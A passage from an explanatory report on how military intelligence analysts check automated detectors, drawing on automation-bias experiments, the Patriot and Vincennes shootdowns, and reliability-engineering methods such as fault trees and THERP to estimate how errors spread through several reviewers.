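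Readers also disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts to check their automated judge, agreement among the people was only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge matched the group's average view better than a typical individual did. An editor may therefore be sure that a rewrite has kept the original doubt, while the next reader disagrees.

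## Do analysts catch the machine's errors?

People who check a machine's output catch some of its errors, let others through, and sometimes overrule it when it was right. Counting only the errors they catch can mislead, because someone who rejected every label would catch every false alarm. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of object separately from their tendency to favor one answer.

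### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an analyst mentally rates how much each vehicle in a video looks like a military truck. Military trucks get higher ratings on average, but haze, distance and odd angles make their ratings overlap with those of other vehicles. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average ratings of military trucks and other vehicles, measured in standard deviations. An analyst with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The criterion is the rating above which the analyst says "military truck". Lowering it has the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold: the analyst finds more trucks but raises more false alarms, and sensitivity stays the same. With the criterion halfway between the averages, an analyst with a d′ of 1 recognises 69% of the trucks and wrongly reports 31% of the other vehicles. An analyst with a d′ of 2.3 recognises 87% and wrongly reports 13%.

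The best criterion depends on how common the trucks are and how much each kind of mistake costs:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(R − F) / (H − M)]

Here p is the probability that a vehicle is a military truck before the analyst looks at it. H, M, R and F are the values of a hit, a miss, a correct rejection and a false alarm. The analyst should say "military truck" only if a military truck is at least β times as likely as another vehicle to look like this one.

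A detector of known quality changes p, so an analyst who applies the same criterion to marked and unmarked vehicles is ignoring the detector's information. A truck is more probable when the detector has marked the vehicle, so the analyst should accept weaker visual evidence in that case and demand stronger evidence when the vehicle is unmarked.

### How many errors could a perfect checker catch?

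Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, work through an example in which the aid distinguishes targets from other objects better than the person does, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 against 1.5. One object in five is a target. A correct answer earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. The aid marks 69% of targets and 7% of other objects.

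In the example, the aid marks an object, and that mark alone would make the object 72% likely to be a target. The person thinks it looks very unlike a target, and that impression alone would make it only 1% likely. Combining the two gives 8%, so the person should overrule the aid. The object turns out to be a target, but Douer and Meyer still count the decision to overrule as entirely reasonable, since it would be wrong only 8% of the time. They also compare the combined estimate with the estimate from each source alone and put the person's contribution at 79%, which shows that the weaker judge can contribute most of the information in a particular case.

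The same figures limit what checking can achieve over many cases. The person's criterion (β) should be about 2.7 without an aid, 0.26 when the aid marks an object and 8 when it doesn't. If the person follows these criteria exactly and makes errors independently of the aid, 1,000 objects would give the following results.

| | Targets found, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 108 | 64 |
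| Aid alone | 139 | 54 |
| Person making the best use of the aid | 148 | 42 |

This ideal checker rejects 24 of the aid's 54 false alarms and finds 16 of the 61 targets it missed. It also rejects seven targets that the aid had marked correctly and adds 12 new false alarms. Total errors fall by less than a fifth, from 115 to 94. An analyst who lets half of a detector's false alarms through may therefore be using it as well as anyone could without a clearer image or another source.

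### When people trust themselves too much

Real people fall short of this ideal. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed an aid's classification of each item. The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by varying how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one, and only the last 50 with each aid counted.

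The researchers measured the person's share in the decisions by calculating how much of the uncertainty about the person's answers remained once the aid's verdict was known. The share is 0% for someone who always follows the aid and 100% for someone whose answers are unrelated to its verdicts.

| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best share for the student | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
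| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row, where weak judges had a strong aid. They gave their own judgment almost four times the share it should have had. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the aid.

The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they had a better chance than most analysts of learning how good the aid was. They also had no reason to fear an unfamiliar kind of failure, whereas an analyst may sensibly give a detector less weight than its test results suggest, because those results may not hold in fog or in another country. Even so, the experiment shows that a person who conscientiously checks a good machine's output can add errors to it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification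 (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, had already argued from theory that a person's real influence is often small even in a major role, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading.

### Wrong boxes on radar images

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment for the US Air Force that came closer to an analyst's job. Twelve observers looked at radar images of a test site in Florida. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck chosen because it resembled the launcher, and a communications van. The observers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They saw 180 images without help and the same 180 with four boxes drawn by a detection algorithm. They could switch the boxes off or ignore them.

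Overall, observers found the launcher in 79% of the images with or without the boxes, and took about as long either way. But their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with the boxes. The results also differed greatly between images.

| Boxes | Launcher found | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Among scattered trees | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 95% | 80% | 63% | 5.5 s |
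| Four, all on background | 71% | 100% | 61% | 51% | 8.3 s |
| Two on the launcher and the truck, two on background | 80% | 95% | 91% | 53% | 5.0 s |
| Three on the vehicles, one on background | 88% | 86% | 96% | 82% | 4.2 s |

See and colleagues concluded that an aid whose boxes are all false is worse than no aid. That may well be true, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because the 71% comes from the 60 images in which the algorithm missed every vehicle, while the 79% comes from all 180. Whatever caused the algorithm to miss those vehicles may have made the images hard for people too, at least among trees. On open ground, observers did better with entirely false boxes than with none, which suggests that the sets of images differed in difficulty. Comparing the same 60 images with and without boxes would have controlled for this, but the published analysis doesn't do so. The difference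 in sensitivity between false boxes and no boxes was also not statistically significant.

The observers usually rejected false boxes, since they found the launcher in 71% of the images where no box contained it. But they knew that every image held a launcher, so they had reason to keep looking when none of the four boxes was convincing. An analyst searching a day's video doesn't have that cue, because most of the video contains no launcher.

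The number of false alarms probably matters as well. In an earlier Air Force simulation that See and colleagues review, people found 67% of targets unaided and 90% with an aid that produced one false alarm per image. The gain disappeared when the aid produced three false alarms per image.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

The best threshold for a detector depends partly on which errors people can correct. Too many false alarms may teach people to ignore the alerts. Misses do harm when people stop looking at what the detector has not marked.

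Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes. To help them, an aid displayed icons above the tanks, with reliability that varied from 25% to 100%. For one group, the aid left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it put tank icons above houses.

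Missing icons never made people less accurate than they had been without any aid, even at the lowest reliability, because people searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. But even a few false icons made people miss more tanks than they did unaided. The false-icon group was more than four times as likely as the missing-icon group to miss a tank, although every real tank in its scenes had an icon, and twice as likely to click on something else. People spent less time searching as the number of false icons rose. Yet the two groups reported similar trust in the aid, so a staff that surveys its analysts' trust could miss the problem.

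Part of the difference may come from how the scenes were built. In the false-icon group, houses replaced some of the tanks, so at 25% reliability only nine of the 36 marked objects were tanks. The group whose aid missed tanks had 36 tanks, 27 of them unmarked. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, with or without false icons. The second group also knew from training that the aid would miss tanks, and they soon saw it happen. Users of a detector that misses one vehicle in a thousand would rarely see a miss to remind them that it can fail.

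Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, got a less clear-cut result when people had other tasks. They gave 24 students three jobs at once in a simulated army vehicle: finding hostile figures around it, handling a robot and answering questions. The students had one of two versions of an aid that signalled the direction of hostile figures, both 60% reliable. One version signalled all ten figures but gave eight false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but signalled only two figures.

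Which type of error did more harm depended on the user. People who had rated themselves good at controlling their attention did worse with the false-alarm-prone aid, apparently because they stopped acting on its alerts. People who had rated themselves poor at it followed that aid and did well, but with the miss-prone aid they waited for alerts that never came. Only 12 people used each version, so the result needs further testing before anyone assigns analysts by questionnaire. This difference between users could help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about which errors do more harm. Chen and Terrence also cite a review that found aids below about 70% reliability were worse than no aid.

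These results suggest that lowering the threshold, an ISR staff's natural response when a miss would have serious consequences, may lead users to look less carefully at every mark.

### Aids that lean one way

A detector can also be better at finding one kind of object than another, in which case whether it marks an object is evidence of what the object is. Suppose that an aid marks 90% of hostile figures and 45% of friendly ones, and that there are equal numbers of each. A marked figure then has about a 67% chance of being hostile, and an unmarked one about 15%, even though the aid doesn't label figures as hostile or friendly. The user should therefore need less additional evidence to judge a marked figure hostile than an unmarked one.

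*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) tested how 28 soldiers used a detection aid in a virtual environment. The aid was biased towards hostile figures, towards friendly figures or towards neither. It helped the soldiers detect figures, especially at night, and they told friend from foe better when a figure was marked. They adjusted their criterion for telling friend from foe in the right direction, but not far enough, a common pattern called "sluggish beta". The researchers suggest telling users about a known bias, which would help most where the bias is stable.

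The form of the advice matters too. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, had people look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. One aid pointed to a place in the bag, and another advised them to pass or stop it. At 90% reliability, both aids improved sensitivity, the pointer more so. At 60% reliability, the benefit of both disappeared. The pointer may have helped more at 90% because people could inspect the spot for themselves. If so, a box around a truck should be easier to check than a written statement that a truck has arrived.

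### Civilians, cadets and aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military identification task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

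Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to algorithms among novices, over-reliance among people who know a little about AI, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

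That interpretation goes further than the measure allows. The curve shows who changes their answers more often, but it combines mistaken changes made on wrong advice with improvements made on correct advice. The average participant also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 50%, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to defer to an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

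Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, partly addressed this problem by separating right advice from wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the algorithm's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer.

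| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice, as the study counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the last row come from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to AI. They are about twice the 3.9% and 9.0% given higher up the table for following wrong advice, mainly because the denominators differ. Those two figures appear to be shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice. The regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so its rates are a better guide to how often a wrong label gets through. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1%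 for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

Even these figures understate the risk to someone who starts with the right answer. There were only two possible answers, so participants who were already wrong agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. If participants were right at first as often as they were during practice, civilians changed about 35% of their correct answers after receiving wrong advice, and cadets changed about 11%.

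The similar rates of rejected correct advice provide little evidence of algorithm aversion in either group, and none that the groups are equally prone to it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but their count of rejections almost certainly includes people who had already given the correct answer and kept it. The advice was correct in only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. For all 229 counted rejections to be real, the cadets' first answer would have had to be wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds, although they had got 77% right in practice.

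The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an organisation that described its software accurately. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

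The difference between the groups in following wrong advice is still worth taking seriously, but the cadets were volunteers from one course, not working analysts, and matching two flat pictures by three features is much simpler than interpreting a scene. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used a chatbot. Training may explain the cadets' result, but the experiment didn't vary training, and the academy's selection of students could have the same effect. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing the machine's.

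That order probably helped them, because an analyst who sees a detector's box before looking at the vehicle has no earlier judgement to defend. The frequent errors may have helped too. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A very reliable detector could therefore make fewer errors in total while its users catch a smaller share of them.

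### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with the automated aid's error, in organisations that habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

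The Tornado's case resembles the experiments in which people accept a wrong label, but the battery's crew had much less information than the cadets. They saw a symbol on a screen and had no picture of the aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, they had about a minute to decide. They checked the label by sending an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but they got no reply. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the modes in which it could have sent the query. The check therefore failed at the same time as the classification, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the wrong label.

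Signal detection theory helps explain their choice. If the object was a missile aimed at their radar, a miss could have killed them, which was a reason to set a low criterion. The base rate was a reason to set a higher one. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The crew could hardly have worked that out in one minute from one symbol.

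The F/A-18 case is a weaker example of automation bias. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. If this account is right, the people involved believed the false track enough to prepare for it, but nobody at the battery decided to shoot.

### Did the Vincennes crew reject a correct identification?

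On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do harm. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected the result under extreme stress. This claim is common, but the US Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gave a different account.

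Aegis had the right data but did not classify the aircraft as civilian, so the crew had no correct classification to reject. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and answering radar queries in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The crew entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy" because it had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared.

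The crew's belief that they faced an F-14 fighter came largely from another transponder reading. An operator reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. According to the inquiry, the operator had to move the queried area by hand to follow the aircraft, and had left it over the airport for about 90 seconds. The reply could therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground. If that is right, someone attributed a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

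Some of the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though it was still climbing. The inquiry attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", its term for unconsciously fitting data to an expected picture. A reused track number may also have contributed. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, used 4131, and the linked systems kept 4131. Later analysts, including Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma in a 2001 paper on data quality, say that 4474 then went to a distant US Navy aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read an accurate altitude, but for the Navy aircraft. Both explanations may be partly right, since a crew that expects an attack is less likely to question a falling altitude reading.

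The inquiry supports a weaker form of the common claim. It judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But he was relying on what his crew told him, and the large screens in front of him did not show altitude. Persuading the crew to trust the machine more would not have moved the transponder query off the airport or put the aircraft's altitude on the captain's screen.

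## How is the spread of an error calculated?

Most experiments on reliance measure one person checking one machine. In a military staff, several people may see a wrong label before it reaches a commander, and whoever plans the work needs to know how many wrong labels will get past all of them. Reliability engineers have done this kind of calculation since the 1970s, mainly for nuclear power plants. They draw a diagram of how failures can combine or follow one another, estimate how often each failure happens, and calculate the probability of the outcome they want to prevent.

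### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means every failure below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate; at an OR gate, the engineer multiplies the probabilities that each failure does not happen and subtracts the result from 1.

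Suppose the bad outcome is that a staff wrongly lists a building as a fuel depot. With invented figures, this can happen in two ways. Either a detector mislabels the building (2%) and the analyst accepts the label (20%), or the database entry is out of date (5%) and nobody checks its date (50%). The probability of a wrong listing is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 2.9%

A perfect detector would reduce this only to 2.5%. If the staff overlooked old dates 10% of the time instead of 50%, it would fall to 0.9%.

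A hospital example has much the same structure as the first branch. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, drew a fault tree for a clinic where a machine-learning model helps physicians read scans. A patient gets the wrong treatment if the prescription is wrong or someone administers it wrongly. The model contributes to a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong and the physicians fail to notice, so an AND gate joins those two events. Mercolli and colleagues regard AND gates as a safety feature and advise clinics to start their quality checks at the OR gates, where a single failure can pass through.

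Mercolli and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable model can have a place in a safe clinic. This holds only if physicians catch most of the model's errors, and the tree contains no probabilities to show whether they do. A companion table scores each failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. A model that lacks robustness gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, while a hardware failure gets 5. They offer the scores as illustrations and doubt whether multiplying them is meaningful. They would lower the model's score for difficulty of detection if the clinic improved its review, so the physicians' actual detection rate is the figure most worth measuring.

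An AND gate can also look much safer than it is if its inputs are wrongly treated as independent. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) describes an operator who must open two valves and has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open each. Both valves stay shut 1 time in 10,000 if the two failures are independent, but 1 time in 100 if an operator who forgets one always forgets the other.

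### Three reviewers and 288 flags

An event tree works forwards from an error and branches at each point where somebody might stop it. The probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it.

Take the hypothetical detector that flagged 90 launchers and 198 other objects, and suppose that three people review the flags in turn. Each reviewer passes a false flag with probability 0.2 and keeps a true one with probability 0.95. A flag survives only if all three let it through. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are

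false flags left: 198 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6

true flags left: 90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 77

The share of flags that are right rises from 31% to 98%, which would be an excellent return on three quick looks.

Reviewers are unlikely to judge independently when they look at the same image and may know what the last reviewer decided. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, accounts for this by raising the probability of a second error after a first. It has five levels of dependence, and Yang and Park (2026) give formulas for them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the next table, N is the probability that a reviewer working independently passes a false flag, which is 0.2 here.

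| Dependence | Chance of passing a false flag that the previous reviewer passed | With N = 0.2 | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 1.6 | 98% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.24 | 2.3 | 97% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 95% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.60 | 14.3 | 84% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 39.6 | 66% |

Under high dependence, about 14 false flags remain instead of 1.6, even though the reviewers are just as careful. The input figures are invented, and the calculation treats true flags the same way in every row, so 77 always remain. Applying the high-dependence rule to true flags too would leave about 81, raising the share of remaining flags that are true in that row only from 84% to 85%.

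Under the high-dependence rule, making reviewers more careful has a limited effect, because even reviewers who would never pass a false flag on their own will pass half of those that the previous reviewer passed. If the staff made all three reviewers twice as careful, lowering N to 0.1, six false flags would remain. If the staff instead reduced the dependence from high to moderate, four would remain.

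#### How dependent are people in practice?

The five levels correspond to degrees of dependence of 0%, 5%, 14%, 50% and 100%. Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them as data came in. Engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to replace them with measurements from students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, and in five pairs it was roughly 50% or more. Each estimate rests on only one or two attempts in which the same student failed at both actions. Pairs that never failed together would have scored zero, so the typical level may well be lower than these published examples suggest. Dependence tended to be weaker when the two actions took place in different parts of the control display, but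 Yang and Park call the whole analysis preliminary.

Their formula would be easy to use on flags. If the first reviewer passed w false flags and the second passed m of the same ones, then

degree of dependence = (m − wN) / (w(1 − N))

where N is the second reviewer's pass rate when working independently. Suppose a staff mixes 200 known false flags into the queue. The first reviewer passes 40 of them and the second passes 24 of those 40. With N = 0.2, eight would have been expected by chance. The degree of dependence is (24 − 8)/32, or 50%, which is THERP's high level.

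*Human Failure Event Dependence* notes that THERP's rules cover only positive dependence, in which one error makes the next more likely. An error can also make the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann observe that people often take extra precautions after finding an error, so a reviewer who has just caught a false flag may check the next few more carefully.

### Bayesian networks

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Suppose that a quarter of the 198 false flags mark look-alikes, such as long fuel tankers, and that each reviewer passes 65% of these but only 5% of the other false flags. The average pass rate is still 20%. Even if the three reviewers never see each other's answers, about 14 false flags survive, nearly all of them look-alikes. THERP's high-dependence rule gives almost the same result.

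This example is a small Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Here one cause, whether the object is a look-alike, has an arrow to each of the three reviewers. The network can also be used to infer a cause from its effects. If two reviewers have passed a false flag, there is a 98% chance that it marks a look-alike, so the third will pass it with probability 0.64. A staff that knew this would give one reviewer a radar image, or some other source in which a tanker looks different from a launcher, rather than put the reviewers in separate rooms.

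A fault tree can also represent a shared cause. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, published a method for this in 2025, and *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Engineers look for one credible cause that could make several human actions fail, and add it to the tree as a separate event. An OR gate combines this event with each individual failure, so if the shared cause occurs, all the actions fail. For example, if 7% of the false flags would fool anyone who saw the image, about 14 would go undetected however many people looked.

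The traditional method assumes that human failures are dependent unless someone justifies treating them as independent, and it can generate tens of thousands of combinations to examine. EPRI's version needs far fewer. It also sets a minimum probability for several people failing together, because multiplying many small probabilities soon gives an implausibly low result. According to Thornsbury and colleagues, a peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of how engineers should identify the shared causes.

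#### A gas separator, calculated three ways

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) shows how much the answer can depend on the method. It uses a published case about a vessel that separates gas from liquid and can explode if the pressure gets too high. Wen uses "AI" to mean automatic control and shutdown equipment, not machine learning. When this equipment fails, people first respond to an alarm and finally shut the process down by hand.

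| Method | Treatment of people | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree from the earlier publication | Left out | 8.15 in 10,000 |
| Layers of protection | Two of four independent layers | 1 in 10 million |
| Bayesian network | 15 influences on human error, such as fatigue and noise | 7.62 in a million to 1.10 in 10,000 |

Layer of protection analysis, a common method in the chemical industry, multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. Wen assumed that the alarm response fails one time in 10 and each of the other three safeguards one time in 100, which gives a combined failure probability of one in 10 million. The Bayesian network's estimate is between 76 and 1,100 times as high. Much of this range comes from the last human step, manual shutdown, which fails in about 0.3% of the cases that reach it under the favourable figures and about 8% under the unfavourable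 ones.

Dependence does not explain the whole gap between the two methods, because their inputs also differ. The network gives sensors a failure probability of 10.5% to 21.5%, while the original fault tree gave its pressure sensor 1.25%. This difference also makes the table weak support for Wen's conclusion that human participation makes up for equipment failure. Wen accepts that such imprecise probability ranges are fit only for comparative study.

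### Where do the error probabilities come from?

All these diagrams need probabilities for human error. Human reliability analysis supplies them, and THERP is its best-known method. Bell and Swain (1983) describe the steps in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. The specialist visits the plant, has operators talk through the task, divides it into small actions and draws an event tree. The specialist then takes a basic error probability for each action from the THERP handbook and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or poor displays. After allowing for dependence between actions and the chance that someone corrects the error, the specialist tests how much the result changes when the inputs change.

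Some of the handbook's figures are for checkers, so they are tempting to borrow here. In the 1980 draft, a checker misses an omission about one time in ten, but misses a valve that a worker has changed without moving it all the way one time in two. Swain and Guttmann explain that workers tag a valve when they change it, and the checker is likely to look only for the tag. An analyst who sees a neat box with a colleague's initials beside it may behave similarly, but that figure does not come from people looking at images. Swain and Guttmann halve the checker's error probabilities when an operator checks a maintenance worker instead of another operator, because they expect people in different jobs to be less dependent on each other.

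The handbook also covers how long an error lasts. In one example, a technician tests a backup generator every week and forgets to reconnect it one time in 100. An inspector overlooks the mistake one time in ten, so the generator is out of service about 0.1% of the time. A second check four days later, which misses the fault 5% of the time, reduces this to about 0.06%.

The same arithmetic applies to a target database, the authoritative record of sites and their functions. Suppose that staff re-examine every entry once a year and get 1% of them wrong. With no other check, 1% of the entries are wrong whenever someone draws up a list from them. A further check after one month that catches 80% of the errors reduces the average over the year to 0.27%. The same check after ten months reduces it only to 0.87%.

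Several later methods account more fully for how people think and the conditions they work in. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, criticise THERP for being laborious and giving little insight into how people think. HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) is simpler. The user picks a general type of task and adjusts its error probability for conditions such as fatigue or time pressure, so the result depends heavily on the user's judgement. CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) treats failures of perception, judgement and execution separately and relates them to working conditions, but it requires specialists and considerable effort.

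The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own family of methods, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), based on five functions: detection, sensemaking, decision-making, action and teamwork. These functions fit ISR better than valve operations do. Missing a truck is a failure of detection, mistaking a house for a depot is a failure of sensemaking, and dropping the word "probably" when one officer passes a report to another is a failure of teamwork. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) adapts the general method to assess particular events and plant conditions.

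IDHEAS also treats dependence differently. The NRC explains that the specialist works out how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts, instead of choosing one of five levels from what the two actions have in common. For the flags, this would mean asking what the second reviewer sees after the first has passed one, whether that is a tick, a name, a shorter queue or nothing. The guidance for this step is recent, and the NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) invited public comments on it until 26 January 2026.

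### Borrowed methods

Engineers developed the formulas for combining sensor estimates with ISR-type problems in mind, and Air Force researchers have applied signal detection theory to people searching radar images. The methods for calculating how errors spread come from other fields. THERP and IDHEAS come from nuclear power, Wen's Bayesian network from a process plant, and Mercolli and colleagues' fault tree from medicine. The depot tree and three-reviewer examples apply these methods to ISR with made-up numbers, so they can show how a result depends on its inputs but not how often real staffs make errors.

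Military records can at least help analysts decide which branches to draw. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority. Decision-makers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants, often because they had linked intelligence to the wrong place or person, or had seen hostile intent in ordinary behaviour. Each of these errors could go under an OR gate. However, the incidents can't be used to estimate the probabilities, because they include only cases that ended in harm. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of decisions in which nobody made the mistake, or someone caught it in time.

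### Are the numbers just guesses?

Critics can object that a human error probability for a judgement about a blurred vehicle is a guess expressed as a precise number. The methods' developers concede much of this. Swain and Guttmann wrote that a large part of their handbook was judgement, adding "We make no apology". Bell and Swain admitted that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making, which matter most in ISR. Errors such as forgetting a valve are easier to count, because workers repeat the same simple act many times and everyone can agree afterwards whether it happened, whereas a wrong guess about why a truck stopped may never be discovered.

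The error probabilities are also too uncertain for a reliable forecast. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, an early risk assessment of American nuclear plants, generally allowed for human error probabilities to be three or ten times higher or lower than the best estimate. If the factor is three, each of the three reviewers might pass anything from 7% to 60% of false flags. Even with independent reviews, between 0.06 and 43 false flags would then remain, so nobody should tell a commander to expect 1.6.

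The usual reply is that a staff can compare two arrangements without knowing the true figures for either. The handbook claims little more than that its probabilities can rank designs and procedures within a plant and support rough comparisons between plants. Sensitivity analysis can test this for the three reviewers by changing the inputs and checking whether the ranking holds. The table shows how many of the 198 false flags remain under the present arrangement and under two possible improvements.

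| Each reviewer's pass rate now | High dependence, as now | Dependence cut to moderate | Reviewers twice as careful, dependence still high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 38.8 | 18.7 | 14.3 |

Cutting dependence is better in the first two rows and worse in the third. The ranking changes at a pass rate of about 0.31, so the staff only needs to know whether its reviewers' rate is above or below that. A trial with a few hundred known false flags would probably be enough to find out. The cadets and civilians who identified aircraft both followed wrong advice at rates well below 0.31, though on a simpler task.

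The comparison also assumes that the new arrangement reduces dependence to the moderate level. With a pass rate of 0.2, dependence would have to fall from 50% to below about 24% for the arrangement to work better than making the reviewers twice as careful. Yang and Park's estimates are too rough to predict whether it would fall that far. If reviewers reject more false flags by being stricter, they will also reject more real launchers.

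On balance, the reply is right about choosing between arrangements but wrong about predicting how many errors will reach a commander. It also has a limit that better data would not remove, because sensitivity analysis changes only the numbers in the diagram. If nobody has drawn a branch for an old record that someone copied into a second database, varying the reviewers' pass rates will not reveal it.

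## What do systems methods find that error chains miss?

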